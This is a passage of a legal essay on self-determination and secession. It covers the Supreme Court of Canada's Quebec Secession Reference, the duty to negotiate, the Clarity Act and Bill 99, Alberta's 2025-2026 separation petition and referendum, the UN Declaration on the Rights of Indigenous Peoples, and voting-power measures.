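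The Court's central finding is that a people's right to self-determination is "normally fulfilled" through internal self-determination, and that a right to external self-determination arises "in only the most extreme of cases" (paragraph 126). The judges based this mainly on international texts that pair self-determination with territorial integrity. Under the Helsinki Final Act, peoples may determine their external status, which the judges read to mean that a people normally does so through the government of its existing state (paragraph 129). The two human rights Covenants do not specifically mention territorial integrity, so the judges argued that the Covenants define the right in terms "normally attainable" within a state (paragraph 130).

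That last inference is weak because, under the same article, peoples may also freely determine their political status, which can mean independence. The judges would have done better to rely on what states do. Toope finds it ironic that they stressed unwritten convention when interpreting Canada's constitution but ignored custom in international law. Dufour and Morin (1999) are harsher. They conclude in *Le Renvoi relatif à la sécession du Québec* that the judgment damages the Court's reputation among international lawyers.

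In his report, Crawford found no case since 1945 in which the UN had admitted a seceding territory outside the colonial context over the objection of the government it was leaving. Votes for independence had not changed this, although most of the referendums he surveyed produced majorities of between 65 and 99 per cent. One of the close votes was in the Faroe Islands, where a majority voted in 1946 to secede from Denmark. The islands' parliament then voted to secede too, but six days later the Danish king dissolved it, and a party favouring home rule won the election that followed. No state recognised the Faroes as independent, and they have had home rule within Denmark since 1948.

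A narrow Yes vote in the 1995 referendum would therefore not have given Quebec a right to leave under international law. The judges were correct, and state practice supports their conclusion better than the texts they quoted.

### The circumstances in which a people might leave

The judges considered three situations in which external self-determination might include secession: colonial rule, foreign subjugation and exclusion from government.

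The judges wrote that the right of colonial peoples to break away was "now undisputed" but irrelevant to Quebec (paragraph 132). Some Quebec nationalists have described the province as a colony. Lombart accepts that the law does not currently recognise a people's own sense of being colonised, but wonders whether it should one day. The judges treated "alien subjugation, domination or exploitation" outside a colonial setting as another clear case for a right to break away (paragraph 133), and later gave foreign military occupation as an example.

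The judges were much less certain that exclusion from government could justify secession. They noted that "a number of commentators" had argued that a people blocked from meaningful self-determination inside its state may secede as a last resort (paragraph 134), and thought the wider wording of the 1993 Vienna Declaration gave this argument some credence. But in the next paragraph they found it "unclear" whether this was established law, and declined to decide because Quebec would not qualify anyway.

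Three paragraphs later, the judges seem to drop this doubt, writing that in each of the three situations the people "are entitled to a right to external self-determination" (paragraph 138). Quoted alone, this sentence can make it look as if the Court recognised remedial secession. However, the paragraph opens with "at best", and in their final summary the judges wrote that such a right arises "possibly" where a people cannot meaningfully exercise self-determination within its state (paragraph 154). The most natural reading is that they assumed the right existed for the sake of argument and then summarised the assumption carelessly.

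The judges' argument for treating exclusion like colonial rule was that in both cases a people cannot exercise self-determination internally (paragraph 135). This is plausible as a moral argument, but as a legal one it is hard to reconcile with the passage from Cassese that they had quoted in paragraph 131. Cassese wrote that only peoples under colonial rule or foreign occupation had received the right to choose independence, on the assumption that they were inherently distinct from the power that ruled them and that their territorial integrity needed restoring. A people inside an ordinary state usually has no separate territory, in this legal sense, to restore, so Cassese's explanation does not cover its exclusion, even though that exclusion may be just as unjust.

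The judges also gave different descriptions of how much exclusion would count. They wrote of a "complete blockage" and of a people whose ability to exercise self-determination was "totally frustrated", but also of a people without "meaningful access to government". A minority with a few powerless seats in parliament would not be completely blocked, but it would hardly have meaningful access. The judges did not need to choose between these thresholds because Quebec was far from meeting any of them, but the choice could matter for a people treated worse.

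### The evidence that Quebec was not excluded

Most of the evidence came from the amicus, whom the judges quoted at length. He wrote that the Quebec people was "manifestly not" oppressed and had suffered no attacks on its physical existence or massive violation of its fundamental rights.

He then listed offices that Quebecers had held. For close to 40 of the previous 50 years, Canada's prime minister had come from Quebec. Quebecers had at various times held all the most important cabinet posts. During the eight years before June 1997, the prime minister and the leader of the opposition were both from the province. At the time of the case, Quebecers were serving as prime minister, chief justice, head of the armed forces and ambassador to Washington, and two other Supreme Court justices were also from Quebec.

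The judges concluded that nobody could plausibly claim that Quebec's population lacked access to government (paragraph 136). Quebecers were fairly represented in legislative, executive and judicial institutions and freely pursued their development within Quebec, across Canada and abroad. The judges then used the wording of the safeguard clause to describe Canada as a state whose government represents the whole people "without distinction".

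The list is good evidence against the kind of exclusion that South Africa practised, but it does little to show that a Quebec people governs itself. A prime minister from Quebec answers to a parliament elected by the whole country and has no duty to follow the province's wishes. Pierre Trudeau, a French-speaking Quebecer, pushed through the constitutional change of 1982 as prime minister over the objections of Quebec's government, yet by the amicus's method his years in office count as years in which Quebec had access to power.

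The amicus's total may also be too high. By Lombart's dates, French-speaking Quebecers were prime minister for about 29 of the 50 years before the opinion. Most of the rest of the total comes from Brian Mulroney, an English-speaking Quebecer. His years count if the people in question is everyone in the province, but not if it is only the French-speaking majority, and the judges had declined to say which. Even without his years, 29 years is enough to show that Quebec was not oppressed.

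Quebec's seats on the Supreme Court are more secure, because the law requires at least three of the nine judges to come from Quebec. But the other six can outvote those three, and Quebec elects only about a quarter of the House of Commons. Quebec can therefore have its full share of representatives and still lose on a question that divides it from the rest of Canada.

Lombart defends the Court's conclusion with better evidence. In addition to Quebecers holding federal office, he points to the powers of Quebec itself, which he calls a "quasi-State". Its legislature legislates on education, health, civil law and natural resources. The province collects its own income tax, runs its own pension scheme and has its own immigration policy. It also belongs to the international organisation of French-speaking states, and Lombart counts 29 Quebec offices abroad, from full delegations to small trade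 outposts.

These powers directly affect whether a people can pursue its own political and cultural development. They belong to institutions that answer to Quebec's voters, and Ottawa cannot abolish those institutions by ordinary law. When the judges answered the constitutional question, they recognised that Quebec's distinct society was one of the essential reasons Canada became a federation in 1867. Oddly, they said little about this when they discussed self-determination. They may have thought it unnecessary because the amicus had conceded the issue.

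### Whether representation is enough

The judges defined internal self-determination broadly, but when they had to decide whether Quebecers enjoyed it, they mostly asked whether Canada's government represented them. They took this test from the safeguard clause, which makes representative government a condition for protecting a state's territorial integrity but does not define what a people may claim inside the state.

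In paragraph 130 the judges held that a state is entitled to protection if its government represents "the whole of the people or peoples" on its territory and "respects the principles of self-determination in its own internal arrangements". The second requirement should have led them to ask whether Quebec's powers were adequate and whether the province had to consent to changes in them. They asserted that Canada met the clause's test without addressing either question.

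In the Court's defence, it was asked only about secession, so it had to establish only that Canada had not treated Quebec badly enough to give it a right to leave. The evidence easily supports that conclusion. But the Court went further and described Canada as complying with the principle of self-determination. A state can violate a people's rights without doing so badly enough to justify secession, and the opinion leaves almost no room for that possibility.

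In his report, Crawford thought that the people of a state exercise self-determination by taking part in its government on equal terms. He treated the recognition of cultural identity and self-government for different peoples within the state as a "distinct issue". International law had traditionally left that issue to each state, and newer developments were still tentative. On his account, which is clearer than the Court's but less comforting, Quebec has no right to secede, and its claims to self-government are a separate matter on which the law has little to offer.

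The judges held that the "continuing failure to reach agreement on amendments to the Constitution" was a matter of concern but not a denial of self-determination (paragraph 137). They found that the constitutional arrangements in force did not put Quebecers in the kind of disadvantaged position covered by international law on self-determination.

This seems right about failed reform. Meech Lake and Charlottetown would have changed the constitution for everyone, so other Canadians were entitled to refuse. If a refusal amounted to denying a people self-determination, any people could create a right to secede by making demands the rest of the country would not accept.

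The 1982 constitutional change is a harder case because the other governments went ahead without Quebec. A speaker at a parliamentary committee, in proceedings published by openparliament.ca, argued that adopting a constitution without Quebec's consent violated the principle behind internal self-determination, which should trouble federalists as well as sovereigntists. The speaker understood internal self-determination as government by a people that controls a federated state. On that understanding, the other governments had changed the terms of Quebec's self-government over its objection. Paragraph 137 deals with failed amendments and does not address this complaint. The Court had ruled in December 1982 that Quebec had no legal power to block the change, which settled the matter in Canadian law but not under the principle of self-determination.

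Seymour (2017), in *Demain, le Québec*, argues more broadly that Canada violates Quebec's internal self-determination. He points to Canada's refusal to recognise Quebec's specific character in the constitution, the possibility that Quebec is a permanent minority on essential questions, and the balance of powers between Ottawa and the provinces. These are serious arguments for constitutional reform, and giving every Canadian an equal vote does not address them. They are much less convincing as grounds for secession under the Court's test. Quebec runs its own schools and courts and can hold a referendum on independence without asking permission, so its self-determination has not been "totally frustrated".

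### The power to leave and the right to leave

The amicus argued hardest from *effectivity*, the principle that international law eventually accepts firmly established political facts. This argument did not depend on self-determination. He argued that even if Quebec had no right to secede, international law did not prohibit it from doing so, and that other states would recognise Quebec if it declared independence and gained effective control of its territory.

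The Supreme Court of Canada answered that a right to act is different from the power to act (paragraph 106). The prediction that Quebec could succeed might be true, but it was a factual claim that did not answer the federal government's legal question. If the amicus meant it as a legal argument, it amounted to saying that "the law may be broken as long as it can be broken successfully" (paragraph 108).

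The judges compared secession with squatting (paragraph 146). A squatter may end up owning land if the true owner waits too long to reclaim it, but this does not mean the squatter had a right to move in. Similarly, foreign governments can recognise a new state only after it has separated in fact. Their recognition gives it a status from then on but does not make the original secession lawful.

This answers the claim that effectivity creates rights, but it does not fully answer the argument that international law does not prohibit secession. A person can be free to do something that no rule forbids, even if nobody has a duty to let them succeed. Quebec might be free in this sense under international law, and Canada would be equally free to resist by lawful means. The judges rejected the argument because they held that international law leaves the legality of secession to domestic law (paragraph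 143). This relies again on the doubtful step they took from Jennings. Without that step, a unilateral secession would break Canadian law but not necessarily any international rule. The difference would be of limited practical value to Quebec, since nobody would be obliged to recognise the new state.

The judges thought that how a province left could affect its chances of recognition. They cited the European Community's December 1991 guidelines on recognizing new states in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union as a sign that legal standards now influenced a decision that used to be purely political. A seceding province that ignored its obligations, including the duty to negotiate that the judges had found in Canada's constitution, could expect difficulty or at least delay in gaining recognition.

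Toope regards the European guidelines as "merely a blip" in a practice that remains political and driven by interest. Germany recognised Slovenia and Croatia a week after the guidelines appeared, and the European Community followed in January 1992, despite considerable doubt that the two states met the standards on human rights, minorities and democracy. His examples weaken the judges' prediction, although the judges had worded it cautiously.

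The judges found no conflict between Canadian and international law on unilateral secession, so they did not need to decide which would prevail (paragraph 147). They also accepted that an unconstitutional declaration of independence might succeed in practice (paragraph 155). Crawford's evidence suggests that success would depend above all on whether Canada came to accept the declaration. Even Bangladesh, the one clear case of successful unilateral secession that he found between 1945 and 1997, entered the UN only after Pakistan had recognised it.

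## Leaving by agreement: the duty to negotiate in Canada

The Supreme Court of Canada found no right to leave unilaterally in Canada's own constitution either, but it held that if a clear majority of Quebecers voted to secede, on a clear question, the federal government and the other provinces would have a constitutional duty to negotiate with Quebec (paragraph 88). The federal government had not asked about any such duty, and the written constitution does not mention one.

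### Where the duty comes from

The judges began by reasoning that a province's departure would change how Canadian territory is governed, so it needs a constitutional amendment, and amendments need negotiation (paragraph 84). They rejected some commentators' argument that breaking up the country was too large a change to count as an amendment. They wrote that the people of Canada, acting through their elected governments, could make whatever constitutional arrangements they wanted, including Quebec's secession (paragraph 85). Spain's constitution does not leave this open, since it rests on the "indissoluble unity" of the nation.

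The governments may agree to a secession. The judges derived a duty to negotiate one from four principles that they found underlying the constitution's text: federalism, democracy, constitutionalism and the rule of law, and the protection of minorities. A referendum has no legal effect of its own (paragraph 87). But every member of the federation may propose constitutional changes, and the judges held that this right obliges the others to negotiate when a proposal is legitimate. A clear vote for secession makes a proposal to secede legitimate.

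The judges also rejected the democratic argument that, if the constitution gets its authority from the people, the people of a province should be able to withdraw from it by majority vote. They called this "superficially persuasive" (paragraph 75), but answered that a province's representatives can commit it to rules that bind later majorities. Such rules, they said, define which majority has to be consulted rather than frustrating the majority (paragraph 76).

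This is a good answer for most provinces but an awkward one for Quebec, which would have to leave under the 1982 amending rules that its representatives never agreed to.

### The two positions the judges rejected

The judges described the duty mainly by rejecting two "absolutist propositions" (paragraph 90). The first was that the rest of Canada would have to accept secession after a clear vote and could negotiate only the logistics. The judges replied that if Quebec could dictate the result, "that would not be a negotiation at all" (paragraph 91). They also doubted that anyone could separate the principle of secession from details such as borders and debt. A majority in Quebec could not override democracy in the other provinces or the rights of minorities.

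The judges also rejected the second view, that the rest of Canada could ignore the vote, because it would mean that every other constitutional principle always overrides the democratic will of Quebecers (paragraph 92). The other governments could not deny Quebec's right to pursue secession as long as Quebec respected the rights of others.

The judges reconciled these positions by recognising two legitimate majorities, one in Quebec and one in Canada as a whole, neither of which "trumps" the other (paragraph 93). The federal government must therefore discuss secession itself, not only more powers for the province, but it may still reject secession after good-faith talks.

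### From the vote to an agreement or a deadlock

A clear majority on a clear question triggers the duty to negotiate. The judges gave no percentage, calling "clear" a qualitative judgement, but they required a result free of ambiguity in both the question and the level of support (paragraph 87).

The duty then falls on all the parties to Confederation, meaning the federal government and every province, including the one that wants to leave. They must follow the same four principles during the talks. The judges expected them to discuss the national economy, the national debt, borders, and the linguistic minorities and Indigenous peoples who depend on the Canadian constitution to protect their rights (paragraph 96). But the judges did not clearly give Indigenous peoples a place in the talks.

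The judges left it to politicians to decide whether a referendum question and the majority supporting it are clear (paragraph 100). Courts will not supervise the talks either, because the judges thought that the difference between defending one's interests firmly and ignoring the other side's "defies legal analysis", and that courts lack the information to judge it (paragraph 101). They still insisted that the duty is legally binding, and explained that the remedy for breaking a constitutional obligation is sometimes political (paragraph 102). This makes it a strange legal duty, since voters are best placed to enforce it against their own governments.

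The judges accepted that even principled negotiations could reach an impasse, and declined to "speculate here as to what would then transpire" (paragraph 97). They added only that secession requires a negotiated amendment, which means that a deadlock legally leaves the province inside Canada.

A deal between the negotiators would not be enough, because legislatures would have to approve the amendment. The judges did not say which of the constitution's amending procedures would apply (paragraph 105), and the stricter of the likely ones requires every province to consent. The Meech Lake Accord failed under a unanimity rule even though every first minister had signed it, and secession would presumably be harder to get approved.

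The only outside check is foreign recognition, which the judges thought would depend partly on how both sides behaved (paragraph 103). Other states would be more likely to recognize a Quebec that had negotiated properly despite "unreasonable intransigence" from the other side, so Canada would also have something to lose from bad faith.

The threat to Canada is probably weak, because territories have rarely seceded successfully without their state's consent. Still, Canada cares about its reputation, and a government that refused even to meet Quebec's representatives after a large Yes vote would struggle to defend that refusal at home and abroad.

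### The Clarity Act and Bill 99

The judges had left "the political actors" to decide what counted as clear, without saying which actors. The federal Parliament responded with the Clarity Act of 29 June 2000, which gives the decision on the federal side to the House of Commons. The Alberta judge Colin Feasby describes the process in *Chief Electoral Officer of Alberta v Sylvestre* (2025). Within thirty days of a province releasing its referendum question, the House considers whether the answer would clearly show that voters want the province to leave Canada and become an independent state. If the House finds the question unclear, the federal government may not negotiate. After a vote, the House decides whether there was a clear majority, based on the size of the majority, the turnout and anything else it considers relevant. At both stages it must take account of the views of Indigenous representatives,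 among others.

The Act rules out questions that ask only for a mandate to negotiate, and questions that obscure the choice by mixing secession with other possibilities, such as a continuing partnership with Canada. The 1995 question would very likely have failed, since it asked about sovereignty after a formal offer of an economic and political partnership. This objection is reasonable, because if voters thought they were choosing a partnership, their Yes would have been weak evidence that they wanted to leave without one.

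The way the House judges the majority is harder to defend. The Act sets no threshold, so the House can wait for the result before deciding how large a majority was needed. The Act also lets one side of the negotiation decide whether it has to negotiate. Letting the seceding province decide would also leave the decision to one side, but a threshold fixed in advance would have avoided much of the problem.

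The federal government's annotated *Draft Bill to give effect to the requirement for clarity* cites paragraphs of the 1998 opinion as authority for the House's role, but it also goes beyond the opinion. The judges said that the governments must negotiate after a clear vote. The draft's preamble adds that it is "incumbent" on the federal government not to negotiate unless the vote is clear. Nothing in the opinion prevents a government from talking to a province whose vote was close or whose question was unclear, and sometimes that would be wise.

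Quebec's National Assembly replied in December 2000 with a statute usually called Bill 99. It asserts that the Quebec people alone may choose Quebec's political regime and legal status, that an option wins a referendum with 50 per cent of the valid votes plus one, and that no other parliament may constrain the people's democratic will to determine its future. A Yes vote of 51 per cent might therefore not lead to negotiations under Canada's law, even though it would win under Quebec's.

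Keith Henderson, a former leader of a party for English speakers' rights and an intervener in the 1998 case, challenged Bill 99 in court. The litigation lasted about two decades. Quebec's Superior Court upheld the law in 2018, and the province's Court of Appeal did so in 2021, because the judges did not read it as authorising secession outside the constitution. The National Assembly can therefore keep its declaration of principle, but Quebec would still need to negotiate secession. The courts did not have to decide whether 50 per cent plus one is a clear majority, which remains a political question.

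### Alberta's petition and the treaty nations

Alberta tested the early stages of this procedure in 2025 and 2026, and most of the litigation concerned who may put the question to voters. Under its Citizen Initiative Act of 2021, voters can force a referendum by collecting enough signatures. In 2025 the legislature cut the number needed for a constitutional question from 20 per cent of eligible voters, spread over two-thirds of the electoral districts, to 10 per cent of the votes cast in the last election. Mitch Sylvestre, a separatist organiser, then proposed a question on making Alberta a sovereign country.

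The Act barred petitions that would "contravene" the Charter (Canada's bill of rights) or the rights of Indigenous peoples, so the province's chief electoral officer asked a court whether this one did. CBA Alberta (2026), the provincial branch of the Canadian Bar Association, reports that Sylvestre tried to stop the referral by arguing that merely asking a question could not be unconstitutional, but the court let the referral go ahead.

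On 5 December 2025 Feasby ruled that the proposal failed the Act's test because independence would contravene the Charter's rights to vote and to move freely within Canada. An independent Alberta would control its own citizenship and borders, and Canada would decide whether Albertans could still vote or live in Canada. More generally, Charter rights are now guaranteed, and nobody could know what would replace them after independence.

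His reasons about the treaties matter more beyond Alberta's statute. Most of the province is covered by Treaties 6, 7 and 8, which First Nations made with Canada before Alberta existed. An independent Alberta would not be a party to them, and First Nations would not have to accept it as one. A new international border would also cut through treaty lands that extend into neighbouring provinces and the Northwest Territories, where First Nations have rights to travel and hunt. Global News quoted his conclusion that First Nations, as founding partners in Alberta's creation, "cannot be ignored or bypassed".

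Feasby accepted that a province may constitutionally hold a referendum on independence, and decided only that the Act did not let citizens initiate this one. On his reading of the Charter, no citizens' petition for independence could ever have passed the Act's test. But the legislature had written that test and could remove it, which it did within a week through Bill 14. The bill took effect on 11 December. Sylvestre filed a slightly reworded question the same day, and the electoral officer issued the petition in January.

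The Athabasca Chipewyan First Nation and three Blackfoot nations challenged the decision to issue the petition in court, and Justice Shaina Leonard quashed that decision in May 2026. Bankes (2026) explains the three reasons in *When is a Citizen Initiative Petition a Dead Parrot?* First, Bill 14 let people with pending applications start again, but the electoral officer had rejected Sylvestre's application three days before the law took effect, so it was no longer pending. Second, the officer had failed to consider Feasby's findings on the treaties. Third, Alberta's government had not consulted the First Nations, as it must when it considers action that could harm rights it knows about.

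The first reason, as Bankes points out, was ordinary administrative law, and anyone with standing could have relied on it. The third is the most important for self-determination and the most open to dispute, since a petition by itself has no effect on a treaty. Leonard answered that the process could not easily be stopped once it had begun. If enough people signed, the government had to hold a referendum and implement the result.

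JURIST's *Alberta judge quashes separation petition for violating First Nations right to consult* reports that the judge also found that approving the petition was the last point at which First Nations could defend their treaty rights in court, because the Supreme Court had treated the later negotiations as political. If she is right, the Supreme Court's 1998 opinion gave First Nations a strong reason to fight over the opening step by keeping courts out of the talks. The Supreme Court probably did not intend this.

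Premier Danielle Smith called the ruling "anti-democratic". Her government appealed on 11 June, and organisers claimed almost 302,000 signatures (Farrell, 2026, *Alberta files appeal on court decision to throw out separatist referendum petition*). A week later an appeal judge, Alice Woolley, said that parts of Leonard's ruling made her uneasy, particularly the reading of Bill 14 (Farrell, 2026, *Alberta judge concerned about parts of ruling that threw out separatist petition*). On 29 June she allowed officials to count and verify the signatures while the larger issues remained undecided (Farrell, 2026, *Alberta separatists gain partial court win on referendum petition*). Smith was still pursuing the appeal on 24 October (Hunt, 2026, *‘We think there were errors made in law’*), so the duty to consult before a petition is not settled law.

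### The vote of 19 October 2026

By then Albertans had voted anyway. Smith's cabinet had used its own power to call referendums and put ten questions on one ballot. Elections Alberta's *Unofficial Results* (2026) gives the wording of the last question. Voters could choose that Alberta "should remain a province in Canada" or that its government should "commence the legal process required under the Canadian Constitution" for a binding referendum on separation.

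Even a large majority for the second option would not have started negotiations on secession, because the vote was about whether to hold another one. Prime Minister Mark Carney decided not to have the House of Commons review the question. Gerard Kennedy, a law professor interviewed in *What happens if the independence side wins in Alberta?* (Appel, 2026), thought this appropriate. He also said the constitution contains no clear process for holding a binding referendum on secession, so it is uncertain what the government would have had to begin.

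The two options also had different legal effects. In *2026 Referendum*, Fluker (2026) argues that a majority for remaining binds Alberta's government under provincial law, because remaining requires no further steps and breaches nobody's rights. A majority for the second option would not have bound the government, since it would have had to take steps that two court rulings had already put in doubt. In his view, the vote to remain should stop the government from reopening the question until after the next general election.

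On 29 October, Lavallee-Koenig (2026) reported the final count in *Alberta referendum official results*: 1,556,316 votes for remaining (74.9 per cent) and 520,233 for a binding referendum (25.1 per cent). Turnout was 70.4 per cent, which Farrell (2026), in *Final numbers in*, describes as the highest for a provincewide vote since at least 1975. In the rural district of Drayton Valley–Devon, only 54.8 per cent chose to remain. Cournoyer (2026), in *Albertans overwhelmingly vote to stay in Canada*, reported that First Nations communities overwhelmingly supported remaining and that the separatists intended to continue.

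Some Alberta separatists had little interest in the duty to negotiate. Appel reports that Dennis Modry, who co-founded the separatist Alberta Prosperity Project, wanted a unilateral declaration of independence immediately after a successful vote, followed by recognition from sympathetic governments. Citing the *Globe and Mail*, Appel adds that separatist delegations had offered the United States access to Alberta's oil, water and pipelines in return for help. The 1998 judges expected foreign governments to reward constitutional behaviour with recognition. Modry's plan relied on the assumption, which is not absurd, that a foreign government might recognise Alberta for different reasons.

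### What a right to ask is worth

Quebec may be a harder test. The Parti Québécois, which had pledged a referendum on independence, won the provincial election on 5 October 2026, two weeks before Alberta's vote, but with a minority of the seats. The National Assembly has to approve a referendum question, so the new government will need votes from another party.

Suppose 53 per cent of Quebec voters say Yes to a plain question about independence on a high turnout. Quebec's government declares victory under Bill 99. The House of Commons decides that 53 per cent is not a clear majority for something so hard to reverse, and the Clarity Act then bars federal ministers from negotiating. Quebec would have a good argument that Canada is breaking its constitutional duty to negotiate, but the Supreme Court's 1998 opinion leaves that dispute to politics, so no court is likely to settle it or enforce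 the duty.

If 65 per cent voted to leave, the duty to negotiate would help the province far more. The House of Commons could hardly call that majority unclear, and ministers who refused to talk would be defying their own Supreme Court. They could no longer claim, as many governments do, that the constitution makes secession unthinkable. Bargaining would still be slow and the terms might be bad, but Canada would have to make offers about secession. The possibility of such a vote may also give a province more bargaining power in ordinary politics long before any vote is held.

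A province can also hold a referendum on secession without federal permission, whereas Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that Scotland's parliament cannot hold one without London's consent. Being able to hold a vote matters even when separatists lose. Three-quarters of Alberta's voters chose to remain, which is better evidence that they accept Canada than a list of Albertans in high office would be.

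The duty to negotiate gives a people that wants to leave a strong version of the right to be heard and taken seriously, which is what Klabbers thought was left of self-determination outside decolonisation. It protects the people best when they are nearly united and the rest of the country is reasonable, which is also when they need it least. It offers little protection if the majority listens but keeps refusing. The law then offers them nothing further, unless they face the kind of oppression that might justify leaving as a last resort.

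Provinces, rather than peoples, can invoke the duty to negotiate. Alberta could do so without anyone deciding whether Albertans are a people. The Crees of northern Quebec and the treaty nations of Alberta have much stronger claims to be peoples, but they could not trigger the duty by a vote of their own. Their treaty and constitutional rights may let them delay or reshape a province's departure, but the 1998 opinion does not oblige any government to negotiate their own departure.

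## What participation and autonomy have to include

A people that may not leave its state depends on the rights and powers it has within it. Lawyers use the term "internal self-determination" for three different things: democratic government for a state's whole population, fair representation of each people in the central government, and a people's power to decide some matters for itself. A state can offer one without the others. A dictatorship might let a region run its own schools, and the majority in a well-run democracy might outvote smaller peoples on everything they care about. Legal support is strongest for democratic government and weakest for a people's power to decide matters for itself, which small peoples usually need most.

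### Three meanings and the texts behind them

The claim to democratic government rests on article 1 of the two 1966 Covenants. *The UNDRIP and the legal significance of the right of indigenous peoples* (Cambou, 2019) explains that the Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, reads the article as a right of peoples to choose their constitution or form of government. In its *Concluding Observations* on Congo in 2000, the committee found that postponing general elections had kept the Congolese people, meaning everyone in the country, from exercising self-determination.

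In *Self-determination and Access to Independence under Current International Law*, Torroja (2022) argues that only a state's whole population holds the right to internal self-determination. In her view, states agreed to this in the 1960s and 1970s, and the right's essential content has not changed since. The whole population decides the status of its territory, so one part of it may not do so alone. This reading fits the phrase "the whole people" in the 1970 safeguard clause, but it leaves a permanently outvoted people with no claim beyond the right to vote.

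The safeguard clause is also the main support for fair representation of each people, at least on the broad reading. The Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination (CERD), which monitors the 1965 treaty against racial discrimination, developed the idea in *General Recommendation XXI* (1996) because ethnic and religious groups often cited self-determination as grounds for secession. The committee defined internal self-determination as all peoples' freedom to pursue their "economic, social and cultural development without outside interference". It linked this to every citizen's right to take part in public affairs, and concluded that governments must represent everyone, whatever their "race, colour, descent or national or ethnic origin". A government that excludes an ethnic group of the same race and religion as the majority clearly fails this test, whereas it was doubtful that such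 a government failed the test under the 1970 wording.

The committee offered much less on self-government. Its definition of the internal aspect leaves out political development, and it placed the right to determine political status under the external aspect. It asked governments only to "consider" letting members of ethnic or linguistic groups engage in activities that help preserve their identity, "where appropriate" and within their own constitutions. A government could satisfy that request with a few language schools, or by considering it and deciding against it. The committee also found no general right to secede unilaterally, though it accepted arrangements that all the parties freely agree to.

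In these texts, even the right to representation belongs mostly to individuals. The Mi'kmaq, an indigenous people in Canada, complained to the Human Rights Committee that they had no seat of their own at constitutional talks on indigenous matters. In 1991 the committee held that the Covenant doesn't give affected groups an unconditional right to choose how they take part in public affairs. Canada could decide who spoke for the Mi'kmaq in those talks, as long as individual Mi'kmaq kept their rights as citizens.

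### The 2007 Declaration on indigenous peoples

In 1970 the drafters of the safeguard clause left out Lebanon's mention of an "indigenous population". On 13 September 2007 the General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples by 143 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Like its predecessors, the Declaration is not a treaty, but it is the first universal text to spell out what self-determination includes for peoples that form only part of a state's population.

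Article 3 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives indigenous peoples the right of self-determination in the words of the Covenants, including the right to determine their political status freely. Under article 4, they may govern themselves in their "internal and local affairs" and have a right to the means to finance that self-government. For decisions outside those affairs that would affect their rights, article 18 lets them take part through representatives they choose themselves, which is roughly what the Mi'kmaq had asked for. Article 19 requires states to consult them in good faith to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them.

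The scope of "internal and local affairs" is vague. A 2005 draft listed education, health, housing, employment and land management, among other things, but the final text has no list. Cambou thinks the omission lets each people design an arrangement to suit its needs. She also agrees with the legal scholars Martin Scheinin and Mattias Åhren that states transferred few powers to indigenous peoples in the following decade, which suggests the flexibility has mostly helped governments.

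The most disputed passage, in article 46, came last. Work on the Declaration had begun in 1982, and the UN's Human Rights Council approved a draft in June 2006. That November, Namibia led a move to postpone the General Assembly's decision, which passed by 82 votes to 67. In January 2007 African governments set out their concerns about self-determination, land ownership, separate political institutions and territorial integrity in the African Union's *Decision on the United Nations Declaration*. They added that the vast majority of Africa's peoples were indigenous to the continent. According to Cultural Survival, an indigenous rights organisation, one proposal from the African states would have removed self-determination entirely. Les Malezer, who chaired the Indigenous Peoples Caucus, called it "offensive".

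*Process to Adopt the Declaration*, a timeline from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, dates the compromise to early September 2007. The two sides agreed on nine amendments, which the steering committee of the indigenous caucus also accepted (Errico 2007, *The UN General Assembly adopts the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples*). Self-determination stayed in article 3. In return, the negotiators added a statement to article 46 that nothing in the Declaration authorises or encourages any action that would break up a state or impair its territorial integrity or political unity.

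The negotiators took those words from the 1970 safeguard clause but left out its condition about representative government, so article 46 protects all "sovereign and independent States". Explaining his vote at the UN General Assembly's *108th plenary meeting* (2007), the Philippine delegate restored part of the condition by saying he understood the protection to cover a state with a government "representative of the whole of the people". That was one delegation's interpretation, and the text does not support it.

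Errico concludes that the right to self-determination that indigenous peoples may exercise is essentially internal. Cambou agrees that the Declaration gives them no right to create new states, but thinks it should not bar a claim to secede. Following Scheinin and Åhren, she argues that it would be discriminatory to deny indigenous peoples an option that other peoples may have.

They disagree less than they seem to. Article 46 limits only what a people can derive from the Declaration. An indigenous people in a territory covered by the law of decolonisation, such as New Caledonia, keeps its rights under that law. If international law allows any people to leave as a last resort, article 46 does not take that right away from indigenous peoples. Errico likewise argues only that they gained no additional grounds for independence. In practice, article 46 may still confine them to internal self-determination,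 because most of them have to rely on the Declaration.

A generous definition of autonomy is of little use to a people whose government denies that the definition covers them. Several governments voted for the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples but narrowed who could use it. India's delegate said that self-determination applied only to peoples under foreign domination, and that everyone living in India at independence, along with their descendants, was indigenous. Indonesia's delegate reasoned similarly and concluded that the rights did not apply in his country.

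Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, though all four had dropped their opposition by the end of 2010. In the General Assembly debate, Australia's delegate refused to let one group "veto legitimate decisions of a democratic and representative Government". Canada's delegate read article 19 as stopping a state from acting on any matter that might affect indigenous peoples until they consented. That reading goes further than the text, which requires states to seek consent in good faith. The Declaration requires consent itself in a few cases, such as relocating a people or storing hazardous materials on its land. The Human Rights Committee and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights have also required consent for large projects that seriously affect a people's livelihood. Cambou calls the result a qualified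 right of veto, which grows stronger as more is at stake for the people concerned.

New Zealand's delegate made the best case against a veto. She said that Māori were 15 per cent of the population and that 17 per cent of members of parliament identified as Māori. She asked, in effect, why a people with more than its share of seats should also be able to block laws when other citizens could not.

### Why a fair share of seats may give no power

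Suppose three peoples hold 55, 30 and 15 of the 100 seats in a parliament, in proportion to their populations. Each people votes as a bloc, and a law needs 51 votes. The largest people can pass or defeat any law alone. The other two hold 45 seats between them, but their votes cannot change any result.

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures this kind of power. To calculate it, one lists every combination of voters with enough votes to pass a law. A voter is decisive in a combination if the law would fail without that voter's support. A voter's index is the number of combinations in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of those numbers for all voters.

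With 51 votes needed, four combinations can pass a law: the people with 55 seats alone, that people with either of the other two, and all three together. The largest people is decisive in all four and the others in none, so its index is 1 and theirs is 0.

If a law needs 66 votes, the largest people can no longer win alone. It can win with either the people holding 30 seats or the people holding 15, and both members of each pair are decisive. When all three vote together, only the largest is decisive, because it could lose either partner and still have enough votes. Of the five times a people is decisive, the largest accounts for three and each of the others for one. Each smaller people has therefore gained one-fifth of the voting power, though its number of seats is unchanged.

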